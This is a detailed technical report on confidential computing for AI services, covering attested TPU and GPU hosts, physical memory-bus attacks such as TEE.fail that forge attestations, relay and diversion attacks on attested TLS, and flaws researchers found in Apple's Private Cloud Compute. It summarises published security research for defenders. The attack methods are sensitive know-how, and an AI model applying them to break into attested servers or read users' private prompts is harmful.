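A lasting database is also hard to reconcile with the promise that Google can't link one person's prompts. The server has to find the right database each time, so it could recognise a returning user even without knowing their name. Hiding which database it opens would take something like the oblivious RAM that Signal uses for contact discovery, but for records far larger than phone numbers.

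Two AI developers could avoid these problems, because their go-between would not need to remember anything between questions.

### The first confidential cloud TPU

On 9 November 2026, AMD announced that its processors would host Google's TPU 8tx and called the system the first cloud TPU system "with hardware-enforced confidential computing". Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI infrastructure at Google Cloud, also said Google was bringing this protection to cloud TPUs "for the first time".

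In the new system, AMD's memory protection extends from the main processor to the TPUs. The processor verifies each TPU's identity and security settings before letting it read protected memory directly. Prompts, model weights and intermediate results stay encrypted in the processor's memory and on the way to and from the TPU. While the TPU calculates, AMD promises "hardware isolation", which is different from encryption.

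The announcement implies that earlier cloud TPUs did not have this protection. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* notes that, according to Google's documentation, customers could not attach TPUs to confidential virtual machines. The 8tx uses the same TPU chip as the 8t, which Google had introduced in April, but has a different host processor and network, so the added protection seems to come mainly from how the TPU connects to a protected host.

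Lohmeyer and AMD were describing a product that customers rent, while the phone service runs on machines that Google has locked down for its own use. The 2025 brief also mentions memory encryption among the service's defences, so the announcement does not establish that Private AI Compute ran on unprotected chips for its first year. But it does help explain the careful wording of "comparable to a typical TEE". The most natural reading is that the TPU side depended more on Google's control of its own machines than the AMD side did. When Apple moved some of its Private Cloud Compute work to Google's data centres in June 2026, the two companies built the platform with Intel and NVIDIA (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026).

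Customers could not yet use the 8tx when Google announced it. Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, lists it as "coming soon" and describes it as meant for governments and regulated companies that want to run models on their most sensitive data. TechRadar points out that Google has not published important security details, so outsiders don't yet know what customers will be able to verify about the TPU or whose key will sign the evidence.

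Google also plans to let selected customers install the 8tx in their own data centres. The customer would then control the building, and Google or another model owner might need protection for its weights. An intermediary between rival developers could use such a machine at a neutral site, so that Google would not control the building. The chip would still be Google's, which would make it a poor choice if Google were one of the rivals.

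## Physical and diversion attacks, 2025–2026: a valid attestation from the wrong machine

An attestation shows that the chip is genuine and identifies the software that started on it. It does not identify who houses the server and can therefore open it. The same chip running the same software would produce an equally valid report in a guarded data centre or in a garage.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, explains that Google publishes the firmware that starts its cloud customers' Intel TDX virtual machines. Anyone with a suitable server can run that firmware at home and get an attestation that looks exactly like one from Google's cloud, because Google signs nothing that ties a particular chip to its buildings. Amazon and Microsoft do sign such a statement for their own clouds. The post, written by an employee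 of Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses TEEs, says Ritual has the same problem.

From autumn 2025, researchers showed the consequences of this gap. Some attached cheap equipment to servers and extracted secrets from protected memory. Others found that someone on the network could redirect a client to a different machine while all the client's checks still passed. The two weaknesses are worse together, since an attacker who can redirect a connection can send it to a server they physically control.

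### Three devices on the memory bus

The three attacks of autumn 2025 all use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. It can read or alter the traffic between the processor and the memory.

| Attack | Servers affected | Cost of equipment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 memory, with Intel SGX or AMD SEV-SNP | About $50 | Access to protected memory, including the power to alter it |
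| WireTap | DDR4 memory, with Intel SGX | About $1,000 | An Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 memory, with Intel SGX, Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key, and other keys from an AMD virtual machine |

DDR5 is the newer generation of memory, and the latest TEEs use it.

The Battering RAM device silently redirects protected memory addresses to locations the attacker controls, which lets the attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay an old copy of it (The Hacker News, 2025). Signal designed the voting rule on its recovery servers to withstand this kind of replay. Battering RAM needs only limited access to the server's motherboard, according to KU Leuven, the researchers' university. The same team broke AMD's protections in 2024 with about $10 of equipment, and Battering RAM gets past the software fixes that Intel and AMD made in response.

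WireTap reads memory traffic without altering it. Intel's server chips encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An observer can't decrypt a value directly but can recognise it when it reappears and gradually work out which data it represents. SecurityWeek reports that researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used this method to extract a server's attestation key within 45 minutes.

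Intel's earlier SGX chips for personal computers did not have this weakness. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel accepted it to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

TEE.fail (Chuang and colleagues, the same group) extends the method to DDR5. SGX and TDX attestations both depend on a single enclave signed by Intel, and the group extracted that enclave's key from a fully updated machine. With the key they could sign a report for any software on any computer. In one test they forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. Two members of the group, van Schaik and Genkin, had forged an SGX report in 2020 with a key they got through software alone. Intel could fix that leak with a microcode update, but it says no such update can change how the chips encrypt memory.

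On AMD's chips, the group extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. This is different from extracting AMD's attestation key, but it still matters to an attested service because the private key that identifies the service to its clients also sits in such a machine's memory. AMD's newest chips stop the hypervisor from seeing a virtual machine's encrypted memory, but this doesn't protect against a device attached to the memory itself.

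An earlier study had put the cost of this kind of equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) points out that an attacker also has to compromise the server's operating system kernel. That would be hard for a cleaner who slips into a data centre, but not for the machine's owner, who already controls the kernel.

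### Networks that admitted anyone's machine

Some blockchain networks let anyone contribute a machine that passes attestation, so an attacker can own one. Secret Network, for example, keeps the contents of its users' contracts private by running them in SGX enclaves that all share one master key. WireTap joined its test network with a forged attestation and received the consensus seed, a secret meant only for genuine enclaves. Green had warned in 2020 that Signal's recovery enclaves would likewise send their database to anyone who forged an attestation.

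TEE.fail broke Secret Network without a forgery by extracting one node's private key directly from its enclave and using it to obtain the master key. A better attestation check when nodes join would not have helped, because the node was a genuine member.

The group also tested BuilderNet, a TDX-based system in which several operators assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions and, in theory, cannot exploit what they see. BuilderNet handles millions of dollars a month. On an instance that was not in production, the researchers showed that a dishonest operator could extract the instance's configuration secrets and trade ahead of customers undetected.

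The test most relevant to AI services used dstack, Phala Network's kit for running ordinary software containers in TDX. Chuang and colleagues forged the Intel report and added a genuine NVIDIA attestation for a graphics processor in a different computer. They then ran two applications without TEE protection, one for hosting programmers' notebooks and one a front end for a language model, and both passed the checks. A user of the language model would have seen Intel and NVIDIA attestations that verified as valid while typing into a computer without that protection.

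After WireTap, the researchers advised these networks not to let arbitrary machines become trusted nodes. According to the Ethereum forum post, every network that published a response either already had some control over who could join or added one, and none said it would keep admitting anyone with a valid attestation. Secret Network, for example, now lets machines in Microsoft's cloud join automatically because Microsoft signs for them, while most other machines need approval.

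### Outside the chip makers' promises

Intel and AMD had said in technical documents years earlier that their TEEs do not fully protect against someone with physical access. Intel's announcement about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), maintains that position and lists the affected products, which include the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6. Neither WireTap nor TEE.fail received a CVE number, the usual identifier in the public catalogue of security flaws. AMD does not plan a firmware update.

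The chip makers are consistent, but their position leaves customers trusting the cloud company not to attach anything to its own servers. The TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes, by the forum post's estimate.

That trust has some basis. The post describes guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance at the largest companies' data centres, and argues that an attack there would involve a chain of people, any of whom might reveal it. Its author worries more about covert methods, especially secret legal orders. In 2023 the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to mention the demand. The author also suggests that a government could combine a cloud company's cooperation with signing keys obtained from a chip maker, but calls this speculative.

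The two AI developers in the earlier example are in a worse position than a cloud customer. If one of them housed the go-between, it would have the motive, time and physical access to tamper with it. A neutral data centre would help, unless a government behind one developer could give the data centre orders.

### Steering a connection to another machine

An attacker may not need to touch the operator's servers. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic, the server normally presents a certificate in which an outside authority confirms its name. Some attested services send an attestation instead. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses these protocols with formal methods, modelling each one mathematically and searching the model for attacks with a program called ProVerif.

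They found that the client checks what software the server is running but not which server it is. Someone who controls the network can therefore redirect the connection to any machine in the world that runs the same software in a TEE, which is called a diversion attack. According to slides from FOSDEM (2026), a conference for open-source developers, the attack is possible because no authority has certified the server's name and the measurement doesn't include it.

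The client may lose little if the other machine is in good order, but it is in danger if the attacker owns that machine. The attacker could run the service's published software on a server at home, where it would produce a genuine attestation with an approved measurement, then extract that server's connection key through its memory. Sardar and colleagues conclude that a single compromised TEE anywhere could break the security of every connection of this type. Publishing software images helps researchers but also gives such an attacker the right program to run.

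Google's Private AI Compute offered users the least to check at launch, but it was well placed to resist this attack. Google's phones checked for a private key that Google's systems would not let a stranger's machine use.

### Seven ways to tie an attestation to a connection

Sardar then studied a separate problem with other colleagues. In a relay attack, the attacker takes a genuine attestation from the right machine and presents it in a connection that the attacker controls. The client is supposed to prevent this by checking that the attestation contains something specific to the connection. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, examined seven choices for that something:

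| What the attestation contains | Where the researchers found it |
|---|---|
| The random number in the client's opening TLS message | WhatsApp's Private Processing, before Meta revised it |
| A random number the client sends for the attestation | |
| A value that TLS derives early in the connection | |
| The server's public key | |
| The attestation's random number and the early value | |
| The attestation's random number and the server's public key | WhatsApp's revised design, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI and an industry prototype |
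| All three of the attestation's random number, the early value and the public key | An earlier draft internet standard |

All seven failed if the attacker could get hold of the server's private key. They have a common fault, which a toy version of the key exchange in TLS makes visible. Both sides know the numbers 5 and 23. The client picks a secret number, 6, and sends the remainder of 5⁶ divided by 23, which is 8. The server picks 15 and sends the remainder of 5¹⁵, which is 19. Each raises the number it received to its own secret power, and both arrive at 2:

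client: 19⁶ mod 23 = 2
server: 8¹⁵ mod 23 = 2

An eavesdropper sees 8 and 19, but with numbers hundreds of digits long could not work out the shared secret. Now suppose an attacker answers the client instead, using the secret number 3. The client receives 10 and ends up sharing the secret 6 with the attacker. The attestation in the most popular design contains only this:

bound value = H(client's random number, server's public key)

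Nothing in the attestation depends on 19 or 2, so it fits the attacker's connection as well as the real one, provided the attacker has the private key that matches the public key and can sign with it.

Sardar and colleagues recommend sending the attestation after the two sides have agreed on their keys, and making it depend on those keys. They also devised a fix for attestation during the opening exchange, but it covers only the keys that protect the rest of that exchange. Sardar believes no fix of this kind can cover the keys that later protect the user's data without damaging TLS in other ways.

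*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* uses a different value. Its tool, TLSLatch, puts a hash of the number the server sent (19 in the toy version) into the attestation. The client hashes the number it received, and if that number was 10, the hashes differ and the client can reject the attestation. The method depends on the approved software inside the virtual machine having generated the number and kept its secret half.

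For WhatsApp, the relay attack is a fault in the protocol's design, but nobody has reported carrying it out against Meta's servers. An attacker would have to extract the private key from one of Meta's protected machines and also get between a phone and that machine, behind the privacy relay and Meta's gateway. An insider at Meta could most plausibly do this, and WhatsApp promises to protect users from Meta too. The Trail of Bits audit had found that attestations were reusable but did not find this fault. Tjaden Hess, one of the auditors, told Sardar that they had not used formal methods.

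### One catalogue entry and many replies

CVE-2026-33697 covers only one product, although news reports used the number for the whole problem. *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, which runs AI jobs on several parties' data inside confidential virtual machines. Of the products affected by the wider problem, Cocos AI is the closest to a verifiable AI intermediary. According to the entry, an attacker must first extract the temporary private key, for example through physical access or a side channel. No patch existed when the entry appeared in March 2026.

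The Cocos AI developers had publicly accepted the finding a month earlier. In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina admitted that the security of their connection depended entirely on the private key staying inside the TEE. They planned a stronger binding and, in the longer term, to look at attestation after the opening exchange. They also stressed that an attacker would have to both break the TEE's isolation and intercept the network, which they called far from trivial. In August they disclosed a more basic flaw, which was that their software could accept AMD attestations in which the field that ties the report to the connection was empty.

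Other responses came over the summer. In July, the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its vulnerable prototype, and the draft standard behind it was withdrawn by its authors the next day. Edgeless Systems published a warning that month about relay attacks on Contrast. Privasys, a smaller company, dropped the vulnerable method in September. Sardar and colleagues list no dated acknowledgement from Meta, and in September they still classed Contrast and Meta's service as vulnerable. They caution that the companies they named are no less secure than others, and they expect closed-source services to be worse.

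The standards question was still open. Sardar (2026) told a security conference in April that an official overseeing the relevant group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, had asked for an exhaustive study of attestation performed during the opening exchange. The successor to the withdrawn draft keeps that method and adds a second attestation later. Sardar and colleagues say the successor's first attestation is still vulnerable to relay attacks, and that the second makes the first unnecessary. Their own document is also a draft, and Sardar co-wrote a competing proposal, so he has a stake in the outcome. The formal proofs do not depend on his stake, and outsiders can rerun them.

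The researchers' argument from severity scores is weaker. They compared the Cocos AI flaw's score of 7.5 out of 10 with lower scores for several hardware attacks, and concluded that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. But WireTap and TEE.fail have no score, because the chip makers don't count them as flaws. These hardware attacks can also readily expose the private key that a relay attack needs. A key could leak without them, for instance if the chip's random numbers were predictable. Some of AMD's Zen 5 processors could return poor random numbers while reporting success, although nobody has tied that fault to a particular attested service.

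Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, replied on behalf of Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software. He argued that one way of building connections had failed, but the hardware and attestation had not. That fairly describes the relay research. His remedy is to attest each machine first, give a secret only to those that pass, and build the connection from that secret. He says an impostor running identical software couldn't attest, so it would never receive the secret. But a genuine chip in an attacker's house can run the same software and attest. Whoever hands out the secret must therefore also know which machines to trust, as Google's internal systems do for Private AI Compute, and clients must trust whoever hands it out.

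### WhatsApp's list of machines

Meta's answer to the problem of the attacker's own server is to publish the identities of the machines it has authorised. An AMD attestation can include an identifier for the individual chip, so a client that enforces such a list can apply a longer rule:

accept = signature valid AND measurement in the log AND chip on the operator's list

A server on an attacker's desk then fails verification, even if it has a genuine chip and runs the right software. An attestation forged with a key stolen from someone else's AMD machine also fails.

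Users who distrust Meta still have to rely on it, because Meta decides which chips go on the list. An entry indicates that Meta claims the machine, but not where the machine is or whether someone has opened its case. A listed machine still meets all three conditions after an insider tampers with it. The list also does not stop a relay attack that uses a key from a listed machine.

An attacker can also steal a chip's identity. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on first-generation SEV-SNP chips. Anyone who had used it on a listed machine could then sign reports as that machine from anywhere.

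Several groups want stronger evidence of who owns a machine than a list on a website. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes proving that a machine belongs to a particular organisation. It argues that a diversion is dangerous only if it leads to a machine that someone can physically attack. Intel has designed a similar mechanism called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which the company running a server signs the processor's identifier. Resetting the processor creates a new identifier and makes old endorsements useless, which would help after a theft. According to the forum post, Intel had not yet released the tools, and AMD had announced no equivalent.

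Another scheme, Proof of Cloud, sends human witnesses to confirm that a given provider holds a given machine. This doesn't depend on the provider's word, but it is slow because someone has to check every processor, and outsiders could not yet search its register. The slowness would hardly matter to two developers who share a single intermediary. Each could send people to watch the installation and record the chip's identifier, and both could then reject any other machine. They would still need a reason to believe that nobody opened the case after the witnesses left.

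### Apple's service in Google's buildings

In June 2026 Apple gave up one of Private Cloud Compute's main advantages by extending it to Google's data centres. Until then, Apple had run the service on its own chips, in servers that it inspected and sealed itself. The new machines use Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA graphics processors and Google's Titan security chip. TEE.fail affects the TDX processors that Intel had sold by the time the attack was published, so these machines are probably vulnerable to anyone who can physically reach their memory.

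Apple's first answer is an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. It serves the same purpose as WhatsApp's list, and Apple presents it as a defence against supply-chain tampering.

For components that an attacker could misuse to take user data out, Apple also requires attestation from at least two independent vendors' roots of trust, so a stolen Intel key alone would not be enough to impersonate such a component. In the dstack test, the researchers paired a forged Intel report with a genuine NVIDIA one they had borrowed, so a second report helps only if it has to come from the same machine as the first. Apple does not explain in its announcement how it ties the two reports together, or name the vendor pair behind each component.

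Apple also chose not to rely on confidential computing alone. A confidential virtual machine's attestation normally leaves out the host software. Apple includes everything from the firmware and the host's operating system to the application in the trusted computing base. It promises to publish all of this software and bars administrators from privileged access to any of it. This makes an attack like TEE.fail harder on a listed machine, because the attacker needs to control the kernel as well as the memory slot. Apple keeps the attested keys in a separate virtual machine that receives no outside input.

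Dionna Glaze, who worked on the transparency of Google's firmware before she moved to Apple in 2025, holds a similar view. The forum post quotes her as saying that removing the host from the trust boundary is a bad goal, since "No security layer has ever been bulletproof." She thinks the value of confidential computing is that it makes it too expensive to force a cloud company to hand over its customers' data.

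Users of the new machines still have to trust Google to guard its buildings and Apple to add only uncompromised machines to the ledger. The ledger can record that a server belongs to the service, but not what has happened to it since it was added. Google also supplies the Titan chip. If Titan were one of the two roots for some component, a dishonest group inside Google would control that root and have physical access to the Intel processor. Apple's June announcement does not mention photographs or tamper switches for Google's servers. Apple also warned that the full protections would be phased in over the summer preview.

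## What outsiders found in Apple's published software in 2026

Apple publishes its server software so that outsiders can look for faults in it. In 2026, Dittmar and colleagues, a university team, reported what they found by taking apart the programs on Macs and iPhones that send requests to Private Cloud Compute (PCC). The same year, Drinor Selmanaj of the security firm Sentry, working alone, reported a fault in the server software, for which Apple paid him $150,000.

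### Following a request out of the Mac

Apple documents how a device should contact PCC but has released only part of the source code, so Dittmar and colleagues had to study the compiled programs. They switched off a Mac mini's system protections so they could use Frida, a tool for watching and changing running programs. Then they asked the Notes app to summarise a text, which requires PCC, and recorded the messages between the Mac's background programs. They later confirmed that an iPhone 16 made for security research used the same implementation.

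The devices followed Apple's published protocol, apart from some details of how they used tokens. One background program checked the servers' attestations and sent the request, while another fetched the tokens and kept them in the keychain, where the device stores credentials. These findings support Apple's description, but the experiments on the protocol changed only the tokens. None of them tested whether a device would refuse to connect if given a false attestation, and a user's privacy depends far more on that refusal than on any token.

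The researchers also criticised how little users can see. The Mac did not show when it was using PCC and had no setting to keep every request on the device. They wrote that turning on Apple Intelligence sends all of a user's emails to PCC for summaries, but their own list of features shows Mail's automatic preview summaries running on the local model. The list is probably right, since it records tests of individual features.

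### Tokens that PCC should have refused

Dittmar and colleagues then changed the tokens stored on a Mac, both the eligibility token and the one-time tokens the device gets in exchange for it, and checked whether PCC still responded. They also tested how many eligibility tokens one device could get.

| Test | Result | What it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Use either or both kinds of token from another Mac | Accepted | Apple's limits on use |
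| Use a one-time token again | Accepted two to five times | Apple's limits on use |
| Use an expired one-time token | Refused | Nothing |
| Blank out the whole eligibility token | Refused | Nothing |
| Blank out its type, random value and signature | Accepted | Apple's ability to block abusers later |
| Keep asking for new eligibility tokens | Six in a row, then refused | Apple's limits on use |

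These faults weaken Apple's limits on a free service, which could cost it money, but they don't expose anyone's requests. The team found that an eligibility token allowed about 1,000 requests a day. A device that collected six could in principle make about 6,000, although a separate limit could disable a token for one to two months after as few as 400 consecutive requests in a day. The servers also did not check that a one-time token came from the eligibility token sent with it, so the researchers could easily gather tokens from several devices in their laboratory and use them all on one Mac. Someone could use the same method to run a business on Apple's servers.

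To refuse used tokens, the gateway has to remember every token it has accepted until that token expires. The researchers restarted the Mac and cancelled its eligibility token to rule out an open connection as the cause of the result. They did not establish the cause, but one possibility is that Apple has several gateways that take time to share their lists of used tokens. An ordinary device uses each token once, so its owner is not harmed. A device that reused a token would let the gateway link two requests to the same source.

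The missing signature check would matter mainly if Apple starts using the eligibility token to block abusers. If the servers still don't check the signature then, a person Apple tries to block could alter the token, though they would still need a valid one-time token to get an answer. But the missing check could help a careful user's privacy. Only the token's random value and signature differ between devices, so a token with both blanked out looks like anyone else's.

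### A salt that links two tokens

The team's most direct privacy finding concerns how the device makes a one-time token. In Privacy Pass, the internet standard that Apple adapted, each token contains a random value. Apple's one-time tokens contain a hash instead:

value in one-time token = SHA-256(eligibility token, salt)

The salt is an extra value stored with each one-time token. Anyone who has the eligibility token, the salt and the one-time token can repeat the calculation and confirm that the two tokens belong together. Doing this for many requests would show which ones came from the same device, but not whose device it was.

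The danger depends on who can get all three items. Apple sends them together only to the server that handles the request, so an attacker would have to break into that server, where they could also read the request. The salt would give that attacker little more, because a device reuses the same eligibility token across requests, and a compromised server that handled two of them could match the two without the salt.

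According to Apple's source code, the salt lets a server check that a one-time token came from a particular eligibility token. The swapped tokens had shown that the servers were not enforcing this check, even though devices were sending a linkable value to support it.

Dittmar and colleagues reported the faults to Apple before submitting their paper. Apple thanked them and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks. That is defensible for faults that mostly affect Apple's own costs. As a result, the research did more to correct the public description of PCC than to change PCC itself.

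### Source code, compiled programs and answers

Apple's published source includes code that checks the signature on an eligibility token, but the live servers accepted a token without a valid signature. A setting may have turned the check off, or the program on the servers may have differed from the source. Without reproducible builds, a reader of the source can't rule out the second explanation. The compiled image is better evidence of what the servers run, but it lacks function names, so a researcher looking for one check must first work out what each piece of machine code does.

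The partial source still helped the researchers build a chat app that sent their own questions to Apple's model, because it described the messages that the Mac's PCC program accepts. Apple reserved this access for its own software, so the app worked only on a Mac with its main protections turned off. The researchers asked the model test questions between December 2025 and early March 2026, then repeated some of them. The answers had not changed, so they concluded that one model had answered throughout, although Apple and Google had announced a new one in January. Outsiders need indirect tests like this because Apple's research tools include only demonstration models.

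Researchers can now query Apple's PCC model without weakening a Mac's security. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Major AI and Developer Tool Updates* (2026) reports that developers with fewer than two million first-time App Store downloads now get free access to Apple's models on PCC. Apple (2026) told developers that they could switch an app from the on-device model to the PCC model by changing one line of code, with a daily limit for each user. But in the same month Apple introduced new models built with the technology behind Google's Gemini, so the winter's results describe a model that Apple is replacing.

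Questioning a model reveals very little about what the server keeps. Dittmar and colleagues found that PCC's answers did not depend on earlier requests, as Apple promises, but a server that secretly kept a copy of each request would behave the same way. Husain and Nguyen demonstrated the problem on their own test servers with 27 public-domain photographs. They ran two programs that returned byte-identical images, but one also secretly kept about 48 kilobytes per photograph. From that data they could rebuild, almost perfectly, the 64-by-64-pixel version that the program had processed.

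The 48 kilobytes were a gradient, the list of numbers that tells a learning program how to adjust a model's weights. If a simple model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds a constant called the bias, the arithmetic is:

gradient for the weights = error × pixels
gradient for the bias = error
pixels = gradient for the weights ÷ gradient for the bias

A program could therefore delete every photograph, as promised, and still keep their content in another form. To notice this, a researcher has to examine how the program uses its memory and network connections.

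### A fault in the program that sets up a server

Selmanaj examined the server's software using the Virtual Research Environment, Apple's kit for running PCC releases in a virtual machine on a Mac. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a fault in darwin-init, the first ordinary program to run when a PCC server starts. The program has full administrator (root) rights. It reads the server's settings, then downloads, unpacks and installs the sealed software packages that make up the rest of the system.

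The fault is a common type called path traversal. An archive is one file that holds many others, each with a name that tells the unpacking program where to put it. The program should reject any name that points outside the destination folder. One of darwin-init's unpacking routines did not check the names, so a doctored archive could place files elsewhere on the server's disk.

Two safeguards could have stopped this. Apple's published source contains a function meant to validate the settings for these packages, but the function was empty, so it approved everything. The settings could also include a hash of each package, which would have exposed a doctored one, but the hash was optional, so an attacker who supplied the settings could leave it out.

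Anyone who read that part of the source could have seen that the function was empty, without knowing machine code. This was weak evidence by itself, because another part of the program might have done the checking. Selmanaj used the Virtual Research Environment to test whether the compiled release did the checking. Apple adapts the boot process for this environment, so a fault found there might not exist on production machines. The best evidence that it did is Apple's decision to fix its server software.

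### What could leave the server

Selmanaj used the fault to change the server's logging settings, so that it sent part of its log stream to a computer he controlled. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* lists what appeared there during test requests:

- the identifier of the app that made the request, and the type of task
- request identifiers and data that group devices together
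- the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the prompt and the answer
- how long the model took to respond

The prompt's token count reveals roughly how long it was. Someone watching this stream could learn, for example, that a request from a certain app contained a very long document, and when it arrived. According to the same report, Apple's source code marks some of this information as unsuitable for public logs. The Space Lab's *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Let a Researcher Write Files as Root* (2026) notes that the published work did not show anyone stealing the text of a prompt. PCC servers are supposed to run only code that Apple has signed, which should have stopped an attacker from using the fault to install a new program.

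An attacker could not have done this from an ordinary internet connection. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the fault's entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, says the attacker needs "a privileged network position", which in practice means control over what a server receives while it is starting. A hacker deep inside Apple's network or an Apple employee might have that control. Apple promises that PCC's design keeps both of them away from users' data, so the fault still falls under that promise, although the requirement makes it harder to exploit.

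The catalogue lists the fault's severity as 6.5 out of 10. Press reports credit that score to Apple, but the entry shows that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added it. CISA counted a high loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, meaning no unauthorised changes to the system. That seems inconsistent with a fault that let someone write files as root. If CISA had also counted a high loss of integrity, the same formula would have given 8.1.

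Apple fixed the fault in release 5E290.3 by validating file paths properly, and the catalogue lists every earlier release as affected. Selmanaj's $150,000 equals the maximum Apple had offered for obtaining users' request data or other sensitive information about them from a privileged position on the network. In its post of 31 July, Sentry promised a more detailed technical paper within weeks, but the paper does not seem to have appeared by early December.

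### An altered server with a clean attestation

Selmanaj also compared the attestations of an altered server and a clean one, and they matched in every field he could inspect. The attestation covered the installed software, which he had not changed. He had added a file to the writable part of the server's disk, and a program read that file when it started.

WhatsApp's service had the same kind of gap, an unmeasured settings file, and Meta responded by limiting what the file could contain. Apple's public description of its fix mentions only the handling of file paths, so it is unclear whether attestation now covers the files that Selmanaj could alter. If it doesn't, another bug that lets someone write to the same part of the disk could have a similar effect.

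The transparency log could not have alerted anyone to the fault, because phones were connecting, as they should, to servers running published, logged releases, all of which contained it. PCC opened to the public in October 2024, and the fault was added to the catalogue in May 2026. If the catalogue is right that every earlier release was affected, the fault was present for up to 19 months. Apple reserved the catalogue number in November 2025, but companies often reserve numbers in batches, so that date doesn't establish when Apple learned of the problem.

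On the day the entry appeared, CISA recorded no known exploitation. This is only mildly reassuring, because a phone checking an altered server would have detected nothing wrong. Apple may have other records that would reveal an attack, such as logs of its own network traffic, but outsiders can't check them.

The danger would be greater for the two AI developers in the earlier example if one of them hosted the go-between. The host would control the network and the start-up settings, so it would already have the position that an attacker on PCC had to gain. A go-between could avoid much of this danger by having no writable disk. It doesn't need to remember anything between questions, so it could start each time from one measured image and a short list of measured settings. The rival's engineers could then check every file that affects how the program behaves.

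### Who reads the images

Publishing a software image helps only if capable people choose to study it. Dittmar and colleagues mention others who used the research environment to debug the iBoot firmware and run a virtual iPhone. That work may reveal faults that matter to PCC, but the people doing it were not checking whether the servers delete requests.

Studying compiled software is also getting easier. Bynario, a security company with seven staff, reported eight working attacks to Apple in 2025. In 2026 it used ChatGPT to find more than 50 in three weeks, according to Sims in *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*. Those attacks were on Apple's other products, but the same tools can search PCC images. Attackers can use them too, and have no reason to report what they find.

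Apple has struggled to keep up with the reports. Sims writes that a flood of false, AI-generated claims led the company to cap the number of reports a researcher can have open and to make those who reach the cap wait 30 days. The cap initially kept Bynario from reporting five of its discoveries, including one that gave an attacker root access to a Mac. Researchers can ask for a higher cap, and Apple has since contacted Bynario. If a report of a PCC flaw were delayed in the same way, attested servers would run the flawed code for longer.

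Outsiders have so far tested PCC's server software on their own Macs, which doesn't show how the live machines are set up. For the part of PCC that runs in Google's data centres, Apple has promised to give researchers access to live servers in a special research mode through its bounty programme. This could help explain, for example, why a signature check in the source had no effect on the live service, but it would not let researchers inspect the servers handling real users' requests.

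Selmanaj had good reason to report what he found, because Apple was paying and he had no use for strangers' request data. A reviewer working for one of the two rival developers might have reason to keep a fault in the go-between secret, because it could be far more useful to their employer as a way into the other side's training records. The developers could reduce the temptation by housing the machine where neither of them can reach it. They could also jointly pay independent researchers to search the same image, so that a fault one side hid would still have a fair chance of coming out.

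## Confidential AI inference clouds, 2025–2026: open models, small operators and a breach

Apple, Meta and Google built attested AI services for their own apps. Smaller companies now sell similar protection to anyone who wants to run an AI model on private data. Their services, called confidential inference clouds, mostly run models with public weights and charge for the text a model reads and writes. Two of these companies, Phala and NEAR AI, grew out of blockchain projects, and attackers broke into both in the autumn of 2026. Confer, which Signal's founder built, applies the same idea to an AI chat app.

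Many AI providers promise "zero data retention", meaning they delete each prompt after answering it, but customers normally can't check this. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains that Phala and others offer attestation as evidence that they keep the promise.

These clouds come closer than Apple's or Meta's service to what the two AI developers in the earlier example need, because both developers could read the program and download the model. But the companies are small, and few people review their software.

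### A protected machine with a graphics processor

The main processor's TEE does not cover the graphics processor (GPU), so these clouds rely on NVIDIA's confidential mode, as WhatsApp's service does. A typical confidential GPU server works as follows:

1. The operator starts a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, which measures the machine's software.
2. The virtual machine asks the GPU to prove what it is. The GPU signs a report on its firmware and settings with a key that NVIDIA certifies. The report includes a random number from the virtual machine, so nobody can play back an old one.
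3. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on a key and encrypt the data that passes between them.
4. A proxy program inside the virtual machine makes a key pair and ties it to the processor's attestation.
5. The customer's software checks the attestations, encrypts a prompt with the proxy's public key and sends it.
6. The proxy decrypts the prompt and hands it to the inference engine, the program that runs the model on the GPU.

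The customer therefore relies on two chip makers and needs a longer acceptance rule:

accept = processor report valid AND measurement approved AND GPU report valid AND GPU attached to that machine

The last condition matters because a genuine GPU report can come from another computer. TEE.fail showed this with dstack, the software kit beneath both Phala's and NEAR AI's clouds. The measured software can enforce the condition by refusing to load a model until it has checked the GPU, but this fails if someone has forged the processor's report. TEE.fail also demonstrated such a forgery.

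The weights need a separate check. *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, Phala's page for one of the models it offers, lists the model's size as 284 billion parameters. At one byte each, the weights would fill 284 gigabytes, far too much to include in the software image that the processor measures at the start. Unless the measured software checks the weights' hash as it loads them, the attestation covers the program that runs the model but not the weights.

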